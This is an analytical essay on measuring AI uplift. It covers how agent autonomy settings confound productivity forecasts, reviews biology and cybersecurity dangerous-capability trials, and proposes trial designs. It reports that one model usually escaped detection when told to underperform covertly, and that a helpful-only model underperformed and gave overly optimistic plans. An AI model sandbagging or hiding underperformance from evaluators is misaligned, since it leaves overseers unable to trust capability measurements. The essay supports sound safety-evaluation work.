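Many forecasts also use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon at a 50% success rate as about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The test had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the interval around its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's later update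 in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

During these tests, the agent works without a person approving or correcting its actions. In ordinary use, people give agents much less to do at once. Opus 4.5 had a five-hour time horizon, but at the time only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

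Anthropic also warned that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's tests have no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. The five hours are also a person's working time, while the 45 minutes are the agent's. An agent that worked about seven times as fast as a skilled engineer would finish a five-hour task in 45 minutes, which would account for the whole gap.

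The success rate weakens the argument further. A model with a five-hour time horizon fails at about half of tasks of that length, so a developer who needs working code soon has good reason to assign shorter tasks or check the work along the way. Some users probably supervise agents more than they need to, but comparing time horizons with turn lengths can't show how many.

Test results also depend on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If an earlier model had scored 60% with the standard setup, comparing that score with the 100% would suggest a 40-point improvement, even though the models differ by only about 10 points on the same setup. But a forecaster who looked only at the 70.3% would underestimate what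 the new model could already do with a better harness.

### Two opposite errors

Autonomy settings can mislead forecasters in the same two ways. If people loosen their settings while models improve, a forecaster may attribute the whole gain to the models. If people keep their settings strict, she may overlook gains that existing models could provide.

Anthropic's code output shows how much the attribution could matter. Output per person was 2.5 times its pre-2025 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic links the first upturn, in 2025, to Claude starting to run code instead of only suggesting it, and the second, in 2026, to models working autonomously for longer. Both changes required better models, but people also had to let the models run code and work longer on their own.

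Output grew by 38% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. If the introduction of auto mode in March raised output by 25% and better models account for the rest, better models would have raised it by about 10% (1.38 / 1.25 ≈ 1.10). The 25% is only illustrative, because it is Anthropic's figure for its customers and may be confounded.

| What continues for another year | Code output after a year | Researcher uplift (β = 0.5, σ = 1) |
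| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The whole 38% growth per quarter | 29 times the old level | 5.4 |
| Only the models' 10% growth per quarter | 12 times the old level | 3.4 |

Today's uplift is 2.8 in both rows, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't show which forecast is right. The forecasts differ because turning approvals off can raise uplift only once, whereas models can keep improving. Auto mode probably contributed less than 25%, since Anthropic's engineers could already turn approvals off before March.

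A forecaster could make the opposite error with data from a company where everyone approves every command. In the web shop example, the researcher uplift at such a company is 1.37, but it could rise to 1.85 with the same model if the staff let their agents work unattended and used the freed time well. A forecaster who took 1.37 as the most that current models can offer would expect no further gain until a better model came out.

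There is some evidence of such unused potential outside the AI companies. Most Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues studied, whereas most of OpenAI's staff did. The others might not gain as much by copying OpenAI, because they may have less work that agents can do alone or too few people to review the results. METR's gap between speed and value also suggests that extra code adds less to research than to code output.

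Forecasters therefore seem more likely to attribute too much to the models than to overlook unused potential at Anthropic, where almost everyone was already using auto mode by July. The reverse seems true of companies that still supervise agents closely. Even Anthropic may have more to gain from looser supervision, because its staff could still run more agents at once or review less of what they produce.

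## Dangerous capability evaluations in biology and cybersecurity

Governments and AI companies also measure uplift to decide how tightly to restrict a model. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. As with productivity studies, the result depends on how much the AI could do by itself and how people used it.

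### An agent alone or a person with help

Evaluators run two kinds of test. In an agent-only test, a model works on a task in a sandbox with no person involved. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have access to AI with people who don't.

An agent-only test resembles cases where someone gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work, or where an AI acts without anyone's instruction. Some safety thresholds concern these cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the "Critical" level in cybersecurity partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. An uplift trial resembles cases where a person of limited skill has access to a model. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons, for instance, depends on whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background.

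Neither an uplift trial nor an agent-only test can replace the other. Suppose a novice solves 10% of a set of problems alone and an agent solves 50% alone, but together they solve only 30% because the novice overrules many of the agent's correct answers. An uplift trial would find a gain of 20 percentage points, although the novice could have gained 40 by submitting the agent's answers unread. If the agent worked with an expert who caught its mistakes, the pair might reach 70%, and the agent-only test would understate the danger instead. Researchers rarely run both tests on the same task, though they need both to know which case they are in.

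### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. Active Site, a research organization, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. The materials were harmless to people, and nobody taught participants the techniques.

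Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

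Other results were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but much less than one would have expected from test scores. For example, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

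#### How freely participants used the AI

Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, switch between them, or ignore them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI.

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although photographs of their cells would seem an obvious thing to ask about. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

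The estimate is thus an average over the ways these novices chose to work, mostly by asking questions and following the answers themselves. An agent could not have done the bench work for them, so permission modes would have made no difference to much of the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

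More autonomy could have helped with the computer work. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right materials, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. An agent with sequence analysis tools might have found some of those errors before the participant ordered anything. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology agents that make far fewer such errors, and warn against using the trial's results to estimate the effect of AI with such tools. The trial probably understates what the same novices could do with a good agent, though perhaps not by much, since they would still have had to do the physical work.

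Active Site studied people working alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should also study groups, because a threat may come from an organization. A group can assign one member to work with the AI and another to do the lab work.

### Thirteen hours at a computer

Uplift was much larger in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or solved programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several chat models and, once an hour, Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web by itself and writes a report. The others had only the internet.

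AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times. The design was also weaker than Active Site's, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and the other 47 were each in only one group.

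The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the scores were 61% and 42%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, and suggested that many trusted it too little. In these tests, supervision seems to have lowered the score, and the trial understated what novices could have achieved by leaving the work to the models.

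The order was reversed on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found questions from this test online. On a long virology task, novices without AI scored slightly higher than those with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on. Finding that paper may be much of what AI would have contributed, so the size of the uplift depended on what the comparison group received.

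### Trials in the system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial that comes close to separating the effect of the person from that of the agent. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders then checked for 18 possible critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. In five other runs, Mythos Preview worked as an agent, with more tools than the version the biologists used.

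Biologists' protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The agent alone averaged 4.0. Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, but Anthropic's text gives no uncertainty interval for any of these differences.

Anthropic added the agent runs to check whether the biologists were getting the most out of the model. The similar averages suggest that they were, at least for this task. But there were only five agent runs, and the agent had extra tools as well as no expert to guide it. The benefit of the tools might have offset the lack of an expert. To find out, Anthropic would also have needed to test biologists working with the agent.

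Averages may also be the wrong measure, because someone with harmful intentions needs only one protocol that works. The best protocol by a biologist with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, while the agent's had three to five. This might mean that expert guidance matters most in the best cases, or only that the biologists' twelve attempts were more likely than the agent's five to include an unusually good one.

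In a second trial, ten biologists used the model for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows what people achieved with the model but not how much the model helped them.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test whose participants used AI much more skillfully. Five biologists each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on the harmless problem of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which ones they were. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model,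 though nobody attempted it without AI to check.

The same card reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An agent working alone has no such user, so an agent-only test may understate what an expert could do with the model.

| Study | People and time | Comparison | Access to AI | Result |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
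| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 8 weeks | Internet only | Any model from three companies, used as they liked | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours | Internet only | Chat models and an automated research tool; use encouraged | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, protocols | 28 biologists, 16 hours; 5 agent runs | Internet only; older model | Model with search and research tools | 4.3 critical failures, 6.6 with the older model, 4.0 for the agent alone |
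| Anthropic, scenarios | 10 biologists, up to 16 hours | None | Model with web search | No plan both greatly improved and likely to succeed |
| Anthropic, crop disease | 5 teams, 16 hours | Specialists and generalists, all with AI | Model operated with an AI expert | Specialists slightly ahead |

OpenAI's list of biology evaluations for GPT-6 Astra includes no new trial with people. To judge whether the model could help novices, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work, along with expert testing and earlier laboratory studies. Active Site's results are a reason for caution, since high scores on such questions did not bring novices much success in the laboratory. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology, and it says further laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

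### Cybersecurity tests without people

In cybersecurity, an agent can carry out the whole task on a computer, and most of the evidence comes from agents working alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built two simulated networks to test such agents. An attack on the first, a company's network, takes 32 steps, and an attack on the second, an industrial control system, takes 7. The agent receives no human help and is limited by a token budget rather than a number of hours.

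With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. An operator could get this gain by paying for more tokens, without any particular skill. The best single run at that time completed 22 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 has since become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

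Token budgets, like approval requirements, limit how far an agent can get before it has to stop. The UK AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens in its shorter cyber tasks, compared with up to 100 million in the simulated networks. It acknowledges that this limit and a simple harness make success rates artificially low. Without the limit, the models would succeed so often that the institute could no longer calculate their time horizons. The limit is sensible for comparing models, but it makes the scores a poor guide to what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

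The error is largest for long tasks. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a human expert a minute, millions on one that would take an hour and billions on one that would take a week. A budget of 2.5 million tokens therefore excludes most work longer than a few hours, even if the model could do it. In tests with the security company Irregular, the institute found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as before. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work.

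OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more help in some ways. In one test, the agent had to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. It received the source code, a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra got the maximum score, and OpenAI concluded from this and other tests, some led by experts, that it had reached the Critical level.

The model had five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earned full credit. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would therefore get full credit for about 83% of flaws. This scoring fairly measures the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the danger from one who would be caught after the first failure. OpenAI also suspects that Astra memorized some of the older flaws during training. On a newer version of the test, with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra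 still did much better than its predecessor.

#### People working with agents

There is much less evidence on how agents change what people can do in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent framework on exercises from a national competition. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. The study can suggest how a novice might work with an agent, but it cannot estimate uplift because it had only one participant and no control group.

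The UK AI Security Institute also had its own engineering and security teams use AI models for two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. The teams found and fixed several real problems. Nobody searched the same system without AI, so it isn't clear how many they would have found anyway.

This gap matters because agent-only tests could understate or overstate the danger. An expert could redirect an agent that had spent hours on a hopeless approach, which these tests don't capture. But a simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one, where defenders can respond. A randomized trial of novices and professionals, each with and without an agent, would show how much a person's skill still matters when they have an agent.

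### Do the tests give an upper bound?

Evaluators can answer most of these objections by explaining that they want to know the most a model could do for anyone, so their tests don't need to resemble ordinary use. If a model without safeguards fails at a dangerous task even with the best tools and plenty of time, a restricted version will fail too. That result would hold under every autonomy setting, so nobody would need to know which settings people use.

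Anthropic and OpenAI both try to estimate the upper limit of what their models can do. In its trials of Mythos Preview with people, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. In its automated tests, it reported the highest score from several versions of the model as an estimate of its "capabilities ceiling". OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer and calls the result a conservative upper bound.

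The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model appears to do better or worse than experts. On OpenAI's set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, experts scored 80%. Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct. These scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. Excluding the refusals, as the nonprofit SecureBio did in its own tests of Astra, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

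Yet the same system card describes OpenAI's capability tests as a lower bound, because longer runs, better prompts or a different harness might bring out more capability. The two descriptions are compatible because counting refusals as correct removes only one reason why a score might be too low. It doesn't give the model a larger budget or an expert to guide it. A score is also an upper bound only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI found that Astra usually escaped detection when told to do badly on a test without being noticed, though there is no sign that it underperformed deliberately in these evaluations.

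Removing safeguards doesn't always produce the strongest version of a model. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. It also gave users overly optimistic plans, a fault Anthropic thinks may be worse than in the released version.

Whether a test errs upward or downward depends on whom the result is supposed to describe:

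| Feature of the test | For a skilled attacker with an unrestricted model | For an ordinary customer of a restricted product |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Chat assistant only | Too low | Too low if the product includes an agent |
| No person guiding the agent | Probably too low | Could be too low or too high |
| Small token budget | Too low | About right if the customer's plan has a similar limit |
| Safeguards removed | About right | Too high |
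| Best of several attempts | About right if failures cost nothing | Too high for someone who tries once |

The right-hand column matters because developers now sell the same model with different restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. If those safeguards work, a test of the unrestricted model overstates what a Fable 5 customer can do. Safeguards did little in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. The study used models from 2025, and both companies have strengthened their safeguards since.

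A lower bound on a model's capability can be enough to show that it has reached a danger threshold. It was enough when OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, because better tools or a more skilled user could only have made the model more dangerous. Deciding that a model is below a threshold requires stronger evidence, in the form of an upper bound. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for novel biological weapons, and the best support for this comes from more than a dozen experts who guided the model themselves, rather than from the trials. Their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4. These ratings reflect what the model can do with expert guidance reasonably well, though experts who had only a few sessions with it may not have learned to get the most from it.

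Hong and colleagues write that the pooled estimate from their trial probably rules out an average uplift above 2.6 times. That limit accounts for chance differences between participants and tasks, but not for changes in the AI or in how people use it. It applies only to novices who mostly asked mid-2025 models for advice, so a trial with today's agents could find a larger uplift without contradicting it.

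## Study designs that separate the setting from the model

To find out how much of a speedup comes from the model and how much from the autonomy setting, researchers can use methods ranging from logging the setting to randomly assigning both. Logging takes very little effort, but only random assignment shows the setting's effect. Random assignment requires far more participants, however, and they can depart from their assignments in ways that logs don't record.

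### Recording the setting in every session

Researchers can use a log to describe how people in a study used AI, and an employer can then check whether its own staff work in a similar way. But researchers can't tell from the log how the autonomy setting affected the results, because participants chose the setting themselves.

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners oversee an agent more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure, so a log needs more than one entry per participant. A useful log includes every change of mode, the allow rules in force, the sandbox's limits, and each prompt with the time the person took to answer it.

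Even the configured mode would not show how often some agents ask for approval. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that uses a developer's decisions to learn when to check in. Two participants could start with identical copies and, a month later, have agents that ask for approval at very different rates, so researchers would have to count the actual prompts.

Supervision is the hardest part to record, because careful and careless approvals look the same in a log. Response times help a little, since someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. Plan approvals have the same problem. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of successfully generated plans, and notes that approval alone doesn't establish how carefully anyone reviewed them. It also describes people who put less effort into reviewing the code because they assumed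 the agent had followed the plan. A study that logs plan approvals should therefore also record how people review the code.

### Fixing one setting for everyone

Researchers can give every participant with AI the same setting, such as auto mode in a standard container, and randomize only access to AI. The trial measures how much AI helps under that setting. Employers that enforce the same setting can use the result, and researchers can compare it more easily with later trials that use that setting.

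A result measured under one autonomy setting may not hold under any other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this problem as "mono-operation bias", in which researchers test one version of a treatment and draw conclusions about all versions.

Participants can also undermine the design without breaking a rule. Software can lock the permission mode, but it can't control how closely people supervise the agent. Some people may stop using the agent altogether. One person in a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". If that person did so in a trial, their unaided work would still count as work with AI.

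The product may also change. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the revised version of Paskov and colleagues' interview study, quotes a researcher who noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" while preparing an experiment. The interviewees want providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. For auto mode, that guarantee should include the classifier, because a stricter classifier would change how the setting works even if its name stayed the same.

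### Three groups

To measure the effect of the autonomy setting, researchers can randomly assign no AI, AI with manual approval, or AI with auto-approve, using the same model and sandbox in both AI groups. If tasks average 60 minutes of active time without AI, 50 with manual approval, and 40 with auto-approve, AI saves 10 minutes with manual approval and 20 with auto-approve. The 10-minute difference between the AI groups is the effect of being assigned auto-approve instead of manual approval.

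Comparing a manual-approval group with an auto-approve group works only if the groups really differ in how they supervise. Researchers can disable broad allow rules, but they can't make participants pay attention. Wu and colleagues found that most people who review code carefully still often approve some kinds of action without close review, so the manual group may check little more than the auto-approve group. In that case, the trial would still measure what a Manual policy achieves in practice, but it would understate what careful approval could do.

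Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed an "amnesty" after the study for control participants who secretly used AI. Participants could admit violations without penalty, and the researchers could then exclude their data. An amnesty would also work for people who stopped reading prompts, but researchers should keep them in the main analysis. Excluding them would leave a manual group of unusually careful developers and bring back the selection problem that random assignment had removed.

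The no-AI condition is the hardest to run reliably, since developers in METR's second trial avoided tasks they might have to do by hand. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to one condition for all tasks, which gives them less reason to hold tasks back but may deter more of them from joining. Researchers who only want to measure the effect of the setting can simply drop the no-AI condition. Some developers might still hold back long tasks because they might have to approve every command, but probably fewer would.

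A trial group that approves only the agent's plan may be worth adding. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising a web agent in a study with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they could see them. A trial with only manual and auto-approve groups could miss the benefit of preventing bad actions, which is separate from the benefit of catching them.

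### Randomizing only the default

Researchers can also leave people free to choose and randomize only the mode in which their sessions start. Suppose 80% of developers who start in auto mode use it, compared with 30% of those who start in Manual. Their tasks average 54 and 60 minutes of active time. The default saved 6 minutes on average, but it changed the mode of only half the developers. If it had no other effect, it saved those developers 12 minutes each:

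effect of the mode = effect of the default / change in the share using the mode = 6 / (0.80 − 0.30) = 12 minutes

Economists call a default used in this way an instrument. The 12-minute estimate applies only to people who keep whatever default they receive. Another 30% would use auto mode anyway and 20% would use Manual anyway, and the trial can't show how the mode affects them. A vendor choosing a default needs the 12-minute estimate, but an employer planning to force everyone into one mode would also need estimates for the other two groups.

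The calculation assumes that the default affects the work only through the mode people use. This would be false if a notice about auto mode encouraged people to attempt larger tasks even after they had switched back to Manual. The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses a mode because the default is the opposite one. Participants are free to switch, but if nearly all of them return to their old mode, the trial becomes almost useless. If the default changed the share of people using auto mode by 10 percentage points instead of 50, researchers would divide by 0.1, which would magnify any small difference due to chance tenfold.

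Vendors could run such trials with little extra work. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in phases anyway and could coordinate the timing with academics. Cursor, however, switched all its users to the agent at once. Anthropic moved Claude Code's Enterprise customers to auto mode later than its Team customers, so researchers could compare the two in September 2026, but companies on the two plans probably differ in many ways. The delay would have been a randomized experiment if Anthropic had chosen the order at random.

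### Two models and two settings

METR randomized the model but not the setting in its November 2026 pilot. With two models and two settings, researchers would have four groups and could measure how each effect depends on the other. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and the models save the same invented amounts as in the earlier example of two trials:

| | Manual approval | Auto-approve |
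| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Older model | 95 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Newer model | 90 minutes | 50 minutes |

Replacing the older model with the newer one cuts task time by 5% under manual approval and by 29% under auto-approve. Switching from manual approval to auto-approve cuts it by 26% with the older model and 44% with the newer one. A forecaster could use these figures to estimate how much of a past speedup would have happened without looser settings.

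Both models have to work under both settings, which rules out some pairs. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't support Opus 4.5, for instance, so a study of that model would need another auto-approve mode, such as bypassPermissions in a container. Participants may watch the stronger model less, so researchers who want to compare models under equal supervision would have to measure attention.

### How many tasks a trial needs

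Task times vary widely, so researchers usually compare their logarithms. If the standard deviation of log time is 1 and a typical task takes an hour, about two-thirds of tasks take between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes. To detect that tasks take 20% longer in one group than in another, researchers need:

tasks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 472

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. Three groups need about 1,416 independent tasks. Each row below changes one assumption:

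| Change | Tasks per group |
| :--- | :--- |
| None | 472 |
| Forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with log time | 302 |
| Everyone does the same tasks, which explain 80% of the variance | 94 |
| Each developer stays in one group and does 20 tasks | 3,162 |
| The default changes the mode of only half the participants | 1,889 |
| Four groups, to detect a 20% difference between the model's effects under two settings | 944 |
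| Significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% | 801 |

A good forecast reduces the number of tasks needed because it accounts for some of the variation in how long tasks take. If forecasts and actual times have a correlation of r, the share of variance left over is 1 − r². In METR's first trial, the correlation was about 0.6, which leaves about 0.64 of the variance. The trial's confidence interval implies a remaining standard deviation of roughly 0.6, so 180 tasks per group would be enough. METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks, so it could have included a third group if those tasks were about as predictable.

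Giving each developer several tasks can reduce or increase the total number of tasks a study needs. Suppose 30% of the variance comes from lasting differences between developers. If each developer works under every condition, those differences cancel and 330 tasks per condition are enough. If each developer stays in one condition and does 20 tasks, the study needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7 times as many tasks as it would if a different person did each one. That means about 158 developers per group. Even with unlimited tasks per person, each group would need about 142 developers.

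That is a strong argument for assigning settings task by task, but habits may carry over from one setting to the next. Someone who has just spent a morning in auto mode may not read prompts carefully in the afternoon. Alternating by week would reduce this problem. Researchers still need a fair number of developers, because a thousand tasks by ten people mostly show how the setting affects those ten.

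Giving everyone the same tasks is the cheapest way to reduce the sample size needed. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes about 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model. Two engineers per task would provide 100 results per condition, just above the 94 in the table, for about $20,000. The 80% in that row is an assumption. The post proposes estimating the time without AI instead of measuring it, so its method suits a comparison of manual approval with auto-approve better than a full three-group trial.

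*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the 0.5% significance level for new claims, because early false positives could mislead a young field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are badly needed for supervision, and closely observing a dozen developers could show whether people in Manual mode read their prompts. But even detailed descriptions can't show whether a 20% gain came from the model or the setting.

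### Which outcomes to record together

A trial of autonomy settings should record both active human time and elapsed time, and researchers should choose the primary measure in advance. In the web shop, the settings ranked in opposite orders on the two measures, so researchers who chose a measure after seeing the results could decide which setting came out ahead. Researchers should also record the number of agents running at each moment and the total work finished in a day, because parallel work can make each task take longer while raising output.

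Studies should measure the quality of the work as well as the time it takes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Graders of code should not know which group produced it. Researchers should also count reviewers' time and check the work again after a month or so to record repairs. Otherwise, a setting that postpones work will appear to reduce it.

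Harmful actions are harder to compare because they are rare. If one action in 10,000 destroys data and each task involves 60 actions, a group with 472 tasks would have about three such events. One group could easily have five events and the other only one by chance. Researchers can count near misses, which are more common, or plant dangerous requests in a sandbox and measure how often people refuse them.

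### Assigning looser permissions ethically

Random assignment will put some cautious people in an auto-approve mode they would not have chosen. It could also put at risk their employer's code and the data of customers who haven't consented. Participants can't fully judge the danger in advance. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers "never know" for certain how an agent will behave, so some experiment in a sandbox first.

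Researchers can sandbox the agent by giving it a copy of the project, no passwords for live systems, and access only to approved websites. This limits the damage, but the agent can still use any open connection to leak whatever it can read. Researchers should also decide in advance which incidents would stop the trial.

The sandbox is also part of the treatment. Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues grant permissions more readily in an isolated environment, so both AI groups need the same sandbox. The result then applies to sandboxed work, and a low rate of damage in the trial is no evidence that auto-approve is safe without a sandbox.

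*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to tell participants about interaction logging and to check that they understood what they agreed to. Planted requests involve deception, and the paper requires researchers who use deception to get approval from an ethics board and explain the deception afterwards.

### What to report

Published uplift studies often omit basic facts. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that it is hard to tell from model cards (the documents developers publish about their models) whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

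Existing standards cover part of what readers need. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, has items on software versions and human–AI interaction, but *Principles and Guidelines* notes that CONSORT-AI assumes a fixed treatment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting model evaluations in chemistry and biology, has only provisional recommendations for uplift studies. These recommendations cover statistical power, incentives and control participants who encounter AI through search engines or use it after hours. *Principles and Guidelines* is the most complete, but none of its 33 guidelines mentions permission modes or sandboxes, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

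| What to report | Existing standards |
| :--- | :--- |
| Model and harness versions, and any changes during the study | CONSORT-AI covers versions; *Principles and Guidelines* also covers changes |
| Permission mode, every switch, and allow rules | No specific item |
| Files, networks and systems within the agent's reach | No specific item |
| Supervision: instructions, prompts shown, response times, interruptions | Partly, under human–AI interaction in CONSORT-AI |
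| Who chose the setting: vendor, employer, participant or random draw | Only the procedure for random assignment |
| Active time, elapsed time and number of agents running | *Principles and Guidelines* asks for active and idle time, but not the number of agents |
| Quality, later repair and harmful actions | *Principles and Guidelines* covers quality and harms, but has no item on later repair |
| How many people departed from their assigned setting, by group | *Principles and Guidelines* asks for compliance with the assigned treatment |
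| The smallest effect of the setting that the study could detect | *Principles and Guidelines* asks for power calculations; *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally asks what a study lacks the power to show |
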